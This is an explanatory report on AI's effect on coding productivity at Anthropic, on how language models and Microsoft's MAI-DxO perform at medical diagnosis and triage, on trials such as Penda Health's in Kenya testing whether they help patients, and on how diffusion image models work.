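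The answer may also be changing as models improve. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks Claude's code was somewhat worse than its engineers' code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Anthropic also estimated that automatic review by Claude would have stopped about a third of the bugs that led to incidents on its website. AI reviewers will have to stop considerably more than that if people are going to read less of the code.

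### What eight times as much code means

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, who helped develop METR's time horizons, estimated how this affected the company's research. Kwa presented the estimate as a personal view that others at METR dispute.

The simplest version assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1. Output is then the square root of the product of code and other work, so eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.83, times the output.

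Other elasticities barely change the result. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra code is worth less, so researchers would shift time from coding to other work. To still produce eight times as much code, they would have needed AI to make coding about 23 times as fast, which would free enough time to raise their output 2.75-fold. At an elasticity of 2, their output would rise 2.91-fold.

The bigger uncertainty is whether the new code is worth as much per line as the old. If AI helps mostly with less important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, a rough figure from METR's 2025 trial, the estimate falls to about 2. Kwa settled on 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. In an internal poll, Anthropic's research staff put their own gain at about fourfold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*,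 but the company thought that was somewhat too high.

Kwa's reasoning also implies an elasticity of at least 0.5, twice the figure from Demirer and colleagues. An elasticity of 0.3 would require coding to be about 114 times as fast and researchers to spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. But the two estimates measure different things, because Kwa considers a researcher's whole job and lets people move their time to where it is most useful, while Demirer and colleagues look at single steps in production and hold human effort fixed. Research code may also face fewer bottlenecks, because a script for one experiment doesn't need a release or customers.

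Even a large gain in researchers' productivity would speed up AI development by less, because progress also depends on computing power. By one formula Kwa cites, researchers who produced 2.83 times as much would make their company's overall research 1.77 times as fast.

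## How good did models become at diagnosis?

By 2026, the best AI systems named the right diagnosis in over 80% of very hard written cases, more than twice the rate of generalist doctors who could look things up. Results were much weaker in studies of older models and in some tests of newer ones that used stricter scoring.

A computer can't check a diagnosis by running it, as it can with code. Researchers therefore mostly give models written descriptions of old cases in which doctors eventually found the answer, and see whether the models reach the same diagnosis.

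### Short case descriptions

In an early study, David Levine and colleagues compared GPT-3 with 5,000 lay people, who could search the internet, and 21 primary care doctors. They gave GPT-3 descriptions of 48 invented patients, some with common complaints and some with severe conditions. For each patient, it had to suggest three diagnoses and decide whether the patient needed care within a day (triage). *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models* (Sorich, 2024) repeated the test with three newer models.

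| | Right diagnosis in top three | Right diagnosis first | Right urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 54% | – | 74% |
| GPT-3 | 88% | 65% | 71% |
| Primary care doctors | 96% | – | 91% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98% | 71% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 96% | 94% |

GPT-3 was far better than lay people at naming the condition, but no better at judging whether it was urgent. The 2024 models matched the doctors at both. These models' most common triage mistake was overestimating urgency, which is safer for the patient but would send more people to hospital unnecessarily.

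Some of the improvement may come from how Sorich ran the test, since the newer models had to reason step by step and then reconsider before choosing. The cases were also publicly available, so the models could have seen them in training. Because Claude got a perfect score, the test can't measure further progress.

### Licensing-exam questions

MedQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient in a paragraph and, in the version researchers usually use, offers four answers. The pass mark is about 60%. Google's Med-PaLM, a language model adapted to medicine, was the first to pass, scoring about 67% in December 2022. Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% the following year. In 2024 o1-preview, a general-purpose model, scored 96% in tests by Microsoft researchers.

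*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes such tests as saturated. The tests also leave out most of a doctor's work. The question writer has already decided which facts matter, which doesn't happen in a clinic. Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* quotes Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health AI team: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." The right answer is also on the page, so the model only has to recognise it. A model that would order every possible test, or stick with its first diagnosis, can still get full marks.

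Besides multiple-choice tests, Google had clinicians judge Med-PaLM's longer answers to medical questions. They rated 93% of them as in line with scientific consensus, about the same as for answers from other clinicians. But the questions were mostly about general health, and answering them well doesn't require working out what is wrong with a particular person.

### Hard cases from a medical journal

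The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly publishes detailed accounts of puzzling cases, with an expert's reasoning and the final diagnosis. Researchers have tested diagnostic software on these cases since the 1950s. The software usually has to produce a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms.

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google model on 302 cases that doctors find very difficult. The model's list of up to ten possible conditions included the right one 59% of the time, compared with 34% for doctors working without help.

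*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview on 143 cases from the same series. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. On 70 cases also given to GPT-4, o1-preview gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one 89% of the time, against 73% for GPT-4.

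The journal's cases could have been in the training data. o1-preview scored 80% on cases from before its training data ended and 74% on later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But there were only about 34 later cases, so the comparison can't rule out that memorization raised the score on the earlier ones.

On five cases that tested decisions about what to do next in a patient's care, o1-preview's median score was 86%. In an earlier study of the same cases, GPT-4 alone scored 42%, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 41%, and doctors with their usual references scored 34%. The gap between o1-preview and the doctors is too large to be explained by chance, but five cases cover very little of medicine.

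o1-preview did not beat people at everything. Given only the first information about a patient, it was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous conditions they can't afford to miss. It also estimated the probability of a disease about as well as GPT-4, with a clear improvement on only one of the problems. On six diagnostic cases that researchers had kept private for years, its median score was 97%, against 74% for doctors with their usual references. With so few cases, that difference was not statistically significant.

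### Real emergency patients

Even hard published cases are tidy, so Brodeur and colleagues also used the records of randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They didn't clean up the records first, according to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026). The full o1 model and two experienced doctors each wrote a differential diagnosis when the patient arrived, again after an emergency doctor had seen them, and again on admission to a ward or intensive care.

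Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. When asked to guess, they answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time. The 2024 preprint covered 79 patients, and the table shows how often each list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 66% | 54% | 48% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 70% | 61% | 51% |
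| Admission | 80% | 76% | 68% |

The version *Science* published in April 2026 covers 76 patients. Its scores on arrival are 67%, 55% and 50%, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An advanced AI model outperforms medical diagnosis in a study*. The title also changed, to *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, which drops the word "superhuman", according to M3 Global Research.

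The model's lead was largest when there was the least information. In the preprint, it found the diagnosis in nine more patients than the better of the two doctors when patients arrived, but in only three more by the time they were admitted. A difference of nine patients at one leading hospital is suggestive evidence, and a different pair of doctors might have done better or worse.

The test also measures diagnosis, which isn't the main job of an emergency department. Brodeur and colleagues note that staff there often have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home before anyone knows the exact diagnosis. A model could also name the right disease but recommend unnecessary tests. David Reich of Mount Sinai Health System, who wasn't involved in the study, told WRVO (2026) that the model was quite accurate, but that the open question was how to use it to improve care.

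### Taking a history by conversation

In all of these tests, someone else had already interviewed the patient. Google built AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to conduct the interview as well as make the diagnosis. To train it, Google generated many simulated consultations in which language models played the doctor and the patient, and another model gave feedback on the doctor's questions.

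Tao Tu and colleagues at Google tested AMIE against 20 primary care doctors, using 159 scenarios and trained actors as patients. Each actor had two text conversations, one with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', and specialists who read the transcripts rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. The actors preferred it on 25 of 26 measures, including empathy.

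Typing probably put the doctors at a disadvantage, since they normally see and hear their patients, and a language model can write a long, considerate message in seconds. AMIE's better diagnoses are harder to explain this way, because it did about equally well when it worked from the doctors' transcripts instead of its own. It seems to have been no better than the doctors at getting information from patients, but better at interpreting it.

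### Diagnosis one step at a time

Testing is the other way to get information, and it costs money. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game in which a player has to decide what to ask and which tests to buy:

1. The player, either a model or a doctor, reads a short opening. In one case, it describes a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat, and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, who hasn't improved on antimicrobial drugs.
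2. The player asks questions or orders specific tests. A chest scan is specific enough, but a request for "blood work" is not.
3. A language model called the gatekeeper, which has the full case, reveals only what that question or test would uncover in a real clinic. It refuses to interpret results.
4. Software adds up the bill. A round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and test prices come from a large American health system's 2023 price list.
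5. The player commits to one diagnosis. Another model, the judge, compares it with the published answer and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same.

Players often ordered tests that the real patient never had. At first the gatekeeper answered "not available", but this hinted that the player was on the wrong track, so the researchers changed the gatekeeper to invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case.

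Because language models served as the gatekeeper and the judge, Nori and colleagues had doctors check their work. The doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers and flagged eight as potentially problematic, none of which gave away the diagnosis. They disagreed with the judge's grades on 5 of 112 diagnoses and thought four of those grades were too strict.

Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator), is software that organises how a language model works through a problem. The model plays five doctors in turn. The first keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that would best tell them apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests, and the fifth checks for mistakes.

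In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, suspected a bad reaction to antibiotics, ordered brain scans and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With MAI-DxO, the same model considered poisons available in the hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed it. This diagnosis cost $795.

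| Player (2025 preprint) | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The widely repeated claim that Microsoft's system was four times as accurate as doctors comes from this table, and it is unfair to the doctors. All 21 were generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience, who would normally refer many such patients to specialists. They also couldn't use search engines, books or colleagues. Microsoft banned searching because the published answers are online. The doctors tried only the 56 newest cases, but this probably didn't distort the comparison much, because the AI systems did slightly better on those than on the full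 set.

### The 2026 version

Microsoft's study, published in *Science* in October 2026, fixed the most obvious problem by letting doctors use reference materials. The doctors diagnosed 36.1% of the hard cases correctly, against 83.2% for MAI-DxO, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. SMARTmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla* reports that doctors without references scored 22%, so access to references narrowed the 61-point gap by about 14 points.

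The closest match to the 83.2% in the preprint is the 81.9% from a single panel with no budget limit. The preprint's 85.5% came from combining several panels, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the system got worse.

Microsoft also added 325 cases that were more typical, taken from the records of people admitted to hospital through an emergency department. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3% correctly and the doctors 46.8%. This partly answers the objection that the journal's cases are too strange for the results to apply to ordinary medicine. But the comparison still included no specialists, and the doctors still had to work through a simulation.

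Neither set of cases shows how a system would assess healthy people. Nori and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they couldn't measure false alarms, because everyone in the journal's cases was ill. The emergency patients had all been sick enough to be admitted to hospital.

False alarms matter a great deal when a disease is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people with a persistent cough has a particular disease, and a model flags everyone who has it and 2% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 people, it would flag one correctly and about 20 wrongly, so roughly 95% of its warnings would be false. The model could still get a perfect score on a benchmark made up only of people with the disease.

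### How much of this is the underlying model?

Most of MAI-DxO's lead over doctors comes from the language model inside it. GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, got 78.9% of the hard cases right in the 2026 study, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. That was 43 points ahead of doctors who had references. Microsoft's orchestration software added about four points and cut the estimated cost per case from $8,400 to about $5,400.

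Orchestration contributes much more with some models than with others, as these results on the hard cases show. The o3 figures come from the preprint, and the GPT-5.5 figures come from Inc. Russia.

| Model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| o3 | 78.6% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |

There is no single correct way to divide the credit between the model and orchestration, because the split depends on which is added first. Going from Gemini 2.5 Flash alone to GPT-5 with MAI-DxO adds about 37 points. If the better model is added first, it accounts for 32.5 of those points and orchestration for about 4. If orchestration is added first, it accounts for about 22 and the better model for 14. Their effects overlap because a strong model already does some of what the five imaginary doctors make a weaker one do,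 such as considering rare diseases and questioning its first guess.

GPT-5.5 doesn't fit that pattern. It is newer than GPT-5 but scored lower on its own, and it gained about 15 points from orchestration. A model's score with a bare prompt therefore depends on both its medical knowledge and how it behaves without instructions on how to proceed.

The results on emergency cases are probably more relevant to ordinary hospital work. On these cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without MAI-DxO, at similar cost, and GPT-5 also gained almost nothing from it. In the preprint, even o3's 3-point gain on the hard cases was not statistically significant, though the cost saving was. Orchestration looks most useful for improving weaker models and for stopping strong ones from ordering too many tests.

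### Why other studies reached worse verdicts

In 2025, Hirotaka Takita and colleagues combined 83 studies of generative AI and diagnosis that had appeared by June 2024. The models' average accuracy was 52%. They did about as well as non-specialist doctors, but specialists were more accurate by about 16 percentage points.

That average mostly reflects GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, because the included studies finished before the first reasoning models came out. The studies also varied greatly in difficulty. GPT-4o put the right diagnosis first in 94% of Sorich's short cases but got only 49% of Microsoft's sequential cases right. A review's average could fall almost anywhere between those figures, depending on its mix of tests. Takita and colleagues also judged three quarters of the studies to be at high risk of bias. The specialists' lead is still a reason for caution, because the recent Microsoft study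 compared its system only with generalists.

The age of the models can't explain the other piece of contrary evidence. In April 2026, less than three weeks before *Science* published the o1-preview study, Arya Rao and colleagues reported a test of 21 models in *JAMA Network Open*. The models named the final diagnosis very accurately but did worse at writing a differential diagnosis, according to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026).

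Rao and colleagues combined five skills, including differential diagnosis and choosing tests, into one score. They plotted each skill on one spoke of a five-sided chart, joined the points and measured the area inside. This method lowers the score of a model with uneven skills. A model that scored 90% on four skills and 20% on the fifth would average 76% but fill only 56% of the chart.

The two April studies probably measured different things, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other on differential diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues mainly checked whether the right answer was somewhere on the list. Judging the whole list is a harder test. Suppose a patient with fever and joint pain turns out to have lupus. A model lists a viral infection first, lupus second and a drug reaction third. The model fails if only its first answer counts, but passes if the right answer can be anywhere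 on the list. It fails again if the list must also include a bacterial joint infection, which can do permanent damage within days.

The same set of answers can get very different scores depending on what counts as correct. On 143 journal cases, o1-preview put the right diagnosis first in 52% and somewhere on its list in 78%. According to epocrates, a reference service for doctors, the score was 97.9% if near misses also counted. The 52% would matter most to a patient whose doctor acts only on the first suggestion.

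Medical publishing is slow, so published results also understate what current models can do. o1-preview was 19 months old when the *Science* study of it came out. Microsoft's October 2026 paper was much quicker, with results for a model from that April, but SMARTmania notes that it still left out GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5.

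## Do better diagnostic models help patients?

Better diagnostic models help patients less than the models' scores would suggest. Language models can improve the decisions doctors make on written cases and the notes they keep. But in a Kenyan trial with nearly 10,000 patients, those whose clinicians had AI did not do significantly better.

### Doctors with a chatbot

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. For each case, the doctors wrote down three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders marked the whole answer without knowing which group the doctor was in.

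The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Goh and colleagues offer prompting as one possible explanation for why doctors gained so little from a tool that did so much better than they did. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while the doctors got no training, and 29 of the 50 doctors had used such a chatbot less than once a month or never. The researchers also suggest that a chatbot might help more if it pointed out findings that don't fit the diagnosis. The 92% is a rough figure because it comes from three runs through six cases.

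Some of the same researchers then changed how doctors worked with GPT-4. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), the doctor and the model each analysed the case, and the model then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. On the same cases, doctors scored 85% when they saw the model's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% with ordinary references. GPT-4 alone did about as well as in the earlier trial, so the redesign probably explains most of the improvement.

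The 75% and 82% figures come from the same doctors, before and after they saw the model's analysis, so part of the gain could come from simply looking at the case again. The 85% is more convincing because a different, randomly chosen group of doctors achieved it.

The redesigned tool sometimes made answers worse. Among doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases but fell in 8%. The model's opinion also wasn't very independent of the doctor's, which limits its use when the doctor is wrong. When the model received the doctor's three diagnoses first, its own list included all three 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first.

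### Fewer errors on paper in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. In 2024, Penda built GPT-4o into its medical records as a tool called AI Consult. Clinicians had to press a button to get advice, which they did in 47% of visits between July and September.

For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 of those visits. Nearly all the advice followed local guidelines, but clinicians changed nothing in 62% of the visits. About 8% of the replies contained harmful advice, and clinicians adopted it at least partly in 67 of those 115 cases. The tool led them to fix only about a fifth of the risks in their own notes. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

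Penda changed the design in January 2025. AI Consult now checks the notes automatically whenever a clinician finishes a section. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow if it has optional advice, and red with a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge but can then ignore.

Penda and OpenAI gave this version to a random half of the clinicians and compared 39,849 visits. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), 108 doctors reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI. Clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reported effects imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with AI and 35% without it.

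Getting clinicians to respond to the alerts took work. At first, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues whose alerts were recorded but hidden from them. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed them how they ranked against each other, and the rate fell to about 20%. In the month before the coaching, diagnostic errors were only 6% lower with AI, which could have been chance.

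The reviewers could judge only what was in the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to add missing details, so a clinician may record an examination they would have done anyway, which makes the visit look better without changing the patient's care. Reviewers also agreed with each other only modestly more often than they would have by chance on whether a visit contained a diagnostic error. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

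Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, but about 60% never answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### What happened to the patients

The main outcome in the next trial was patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Interviewers who didn't know the assignments phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later. The researchers counted treatment as a failure if a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or more advanced care, or suffered harm, for example from a missed diagnosis.

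The notes were again rated better with AI. When Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a more favourable rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI as without it. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients seen with AI (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% of those seen without it (94 of 4,654).

The trial's main result nevertheless leans in favour of AI. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of no failure) with AI were 0.77 times the odds without it. In the raw counts, the odds with AI were 1.08 times the odds without it.

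That matters because the researchers randomized clinicians, and the two groups' patients ended up spread very unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example shows how this can reverse a result:

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
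| Clinic B | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 60 of 3,000 (2%) |
| Both clinics | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

AI cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the AI group has more failures in total because most of its patients went to the clinic with the higher failure rate. Something similar probably happened in Kenya, where the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. Those 14 estimates aren't independent, though, because the statistical model pulls the clinics' estimates towards each other.

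NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. That figure is the fall in the adjusted odds of failure, but the actual number of failures was slightly higher with AI.

The odds ratio for treatment failure with AI was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. If treatment fails for 20 in 1,000 patients without AI, that would mean 15 or 16 failures with it, with an interval of 11 to 22. AI might have nearly halved failures or slightly increased them, so the trial doesn't show that the tool has no effect. The trial was designed to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

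### Why fewer errors may not change outcomes

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better even if the diagnosis is wrong. The 2025 study implies that AI Consult prevents about 55 diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits. If 1 in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure within two weeks, AI Consult would prevent about three failures per 1,000 patients, cutting the total from 20 to 17. That reduction is well within the trial's interval and far too small for a trial of this size to detect, so the two Kenyan studies don't contradict each other.

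Clinicians also passed up a lot of good advice. The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' choice was justified only 28% of the time.

Diagnosis is also only one stage of care, and problems at later stages can limit its benefit. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, only 24% of those without AI and 17% of those with it started treatment. Even if all of them had, the 14-day trial would have been too short to show much health benefit, because high blood pressure does its damage over years.

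Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted Njeri to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. Finding the defect could matter a great deal to the child, but the trial might not have counted missing it as a failure if he had seemed well two weeks later.

Better notes may also exaggerate the change in care, because clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into them. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly to feverish patients or diagnosed malnutrition in children. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so clinics with weaker care might gain more.

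The tool could be worth using even if its benefits are small. The model cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower with AI. The researchers did this analysis after the trial, and it leaves out the cost of building and running the rest of the system.

### People without medical training

Members of the public have even more trouble getting good answers from these models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of imaginary medical problems and asked them to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

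When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did significantly better than the people using the models at naming a condition, and about equally well at choosing what to do.

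Much of the loss happened before the model gave its answer. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. When none came up, it was often because people had left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, people began by giving incomplete information. The rest of the loss happened after the model answered. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of which were right, and people were barely better than chance at picking the right ones.

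The models were also inconsistent. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care.

When Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with simulated users, the models scored better, and the results only weakly predicted how real people would do. That is a reason to be careful with tests in which one language model plays the patient for another. However, the human participants weren't ill, and someone with a terrible headache might describe it more fully than someone working from a script.

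### Does ChatGPT Health miss emergencies?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The following month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that the chatbot had underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies.

That figure is based on a narrow set of cases. The test included 60 case descriptions, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms. Only four of the 60 were clear emergencies, all either severe asthma attacks or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 33 of the 64 responses to these four cases, and 28 of the 33 were about asthma. It made no such mistakes in 128 responses to a separate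 set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis.

The test also required the chatbot to pick one of four letters and barred it from asking questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the cases to six other models. On the four emergencies, the models recommended care that was not urgent enough in 17% of responses to the original prompts. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might describe them and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. When the models had to pick a letter for the same rewritten cases, it was 21%.

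The scale explains much of this, because it had no option between seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours and going to the emergency department now. Every free-text answer that counted as too relaxed included advice to get care the same day. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would fail real people, though its trouble with the asthma cases is still worrying.

Another failure is harder to attribute to the multiple-choice format. In one case, a 27-year-old patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 versions of the case that gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added normal test results, even though those results are irrelevant to suicide risk.

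Newer chatbots still miss some urgent cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated urgency in 4.7% of responses and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. For high-risk cases, the rates were 8% and 22%.

### A specialized tool with a fixed job

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening got clearer results with a different kind of AI, which analyzes images rather than generating text. The software marks suspicious areas on each mammogram and gives it a risk score, which determines whether one or two radiologists read it. The software receives the whole image every time, so nobody has to decide when to consult it or what information to give it.

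Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results for about 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet*. Radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and false alarms didn't increase. In earlier results from the trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

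Even this trial, which had about 11 times as many participants as the Kenyan one and focused on a single disease, hasn't shown that women live longer with AI screening. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which are closer to what matters for patients, were 12% less common with AI, but that could have been chance.

### Trials of old models

By the time a trial's results are published, many people have usually stopped using the model it tested. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Goh and colleagues tested it that November and December and published their results on 28 October 2024, 19 months after the model's release. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and Bean and colleagues published their results for it on 9 February 2026, almost 21 months later. The results of the Kenyan trial, which also tested GPT-4o, came more than two years after the model's release.

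By then, GPT-5 had been free to ChatGPT users for most of a year. Even o3, an earlier model, had done far better than GPT-4o on hard cases in Microsoft's 2025 tests. Newer models may well help patients more, especially if they ask better questions. But GPT-4 already outscored the doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial, and giving doctors access to it barely helped them. A stronger model won't close that gap by itself if people still leave out symptoms or ignore good advice.

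### Who uses these tools, and what regulators allow

Doctors adopted AI without waiting for the trials. The American Medical Association found that the share of physicians using AI at work rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026, according to *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI*. Those figures include tools for paperwork and scheduling, so they don't measure how many doctors use AI for diagnosis.

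Surveys cited by Bean and colleagues found that one in six American adults, or roughly 45 million people, asked chatbots for health information at least once a month. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* attributes to OpenAI a much higher figure of around 40 million American adults a day. The two figures are hard to reconcile, though use may have grown since the surveys, or OpenAI's number may include people in other countries.

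Much of this software can reach users without a regulator testing it first. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, though the trial still needed ethical approval. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from medical device rules, provided it advises health professionals and lets them check the basis of its recommendations for themselves. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, such as mammograms.

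It doesn't cover advice to patients either, but a product that offers general health information rather than a diagnosis may fall outside the device rules. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that consumer health chatbots may need safety checks before release, as medical devices do. Millions of people were already using ChatGPT Health when they published their test.

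## How good did generated images, video and sound become?

By 2025, people in many tests were only slightly better than chance at telling generated faces, voices and short video clips from real ones. In 2020, the best systems made convincing pictures of only a few subjects, such as faces. Making output look real has proved easier than making it match an exact request, and 2026 models still have trouble with complicated movement and crowded text.

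### How diffusion works

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, could produce high-quality results. Training works like this:

1. Take a picture from the training set and pick a random step number from 1 to 1,000.
2. Mix random noise into the picture. The higher the step number, the more noise.
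3. Give the network the noisy picture and the step number, and have it estimate the noise.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the real noise. Then repeat with another picture.

The mixture in the second step is

noisy picture = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

where a falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. With the schedule that Ho, Jain and Abbeel chose, the original has a weight of 0.72 at step 250 and the noise 0.69. At step 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and at step 1,000 the original's weight is below 0.01.

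To make a new picture, software starts with pure noise at step 1,000. At each step, the network estimates the noise, and the software subtracts a small part of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise. Removing all the noise at once would produce a blurry image, because the network's best estimate from pure noise is an average of everything the picture could be. With small steps, the rough layout appears first, and the network can then fill in details that fit it.

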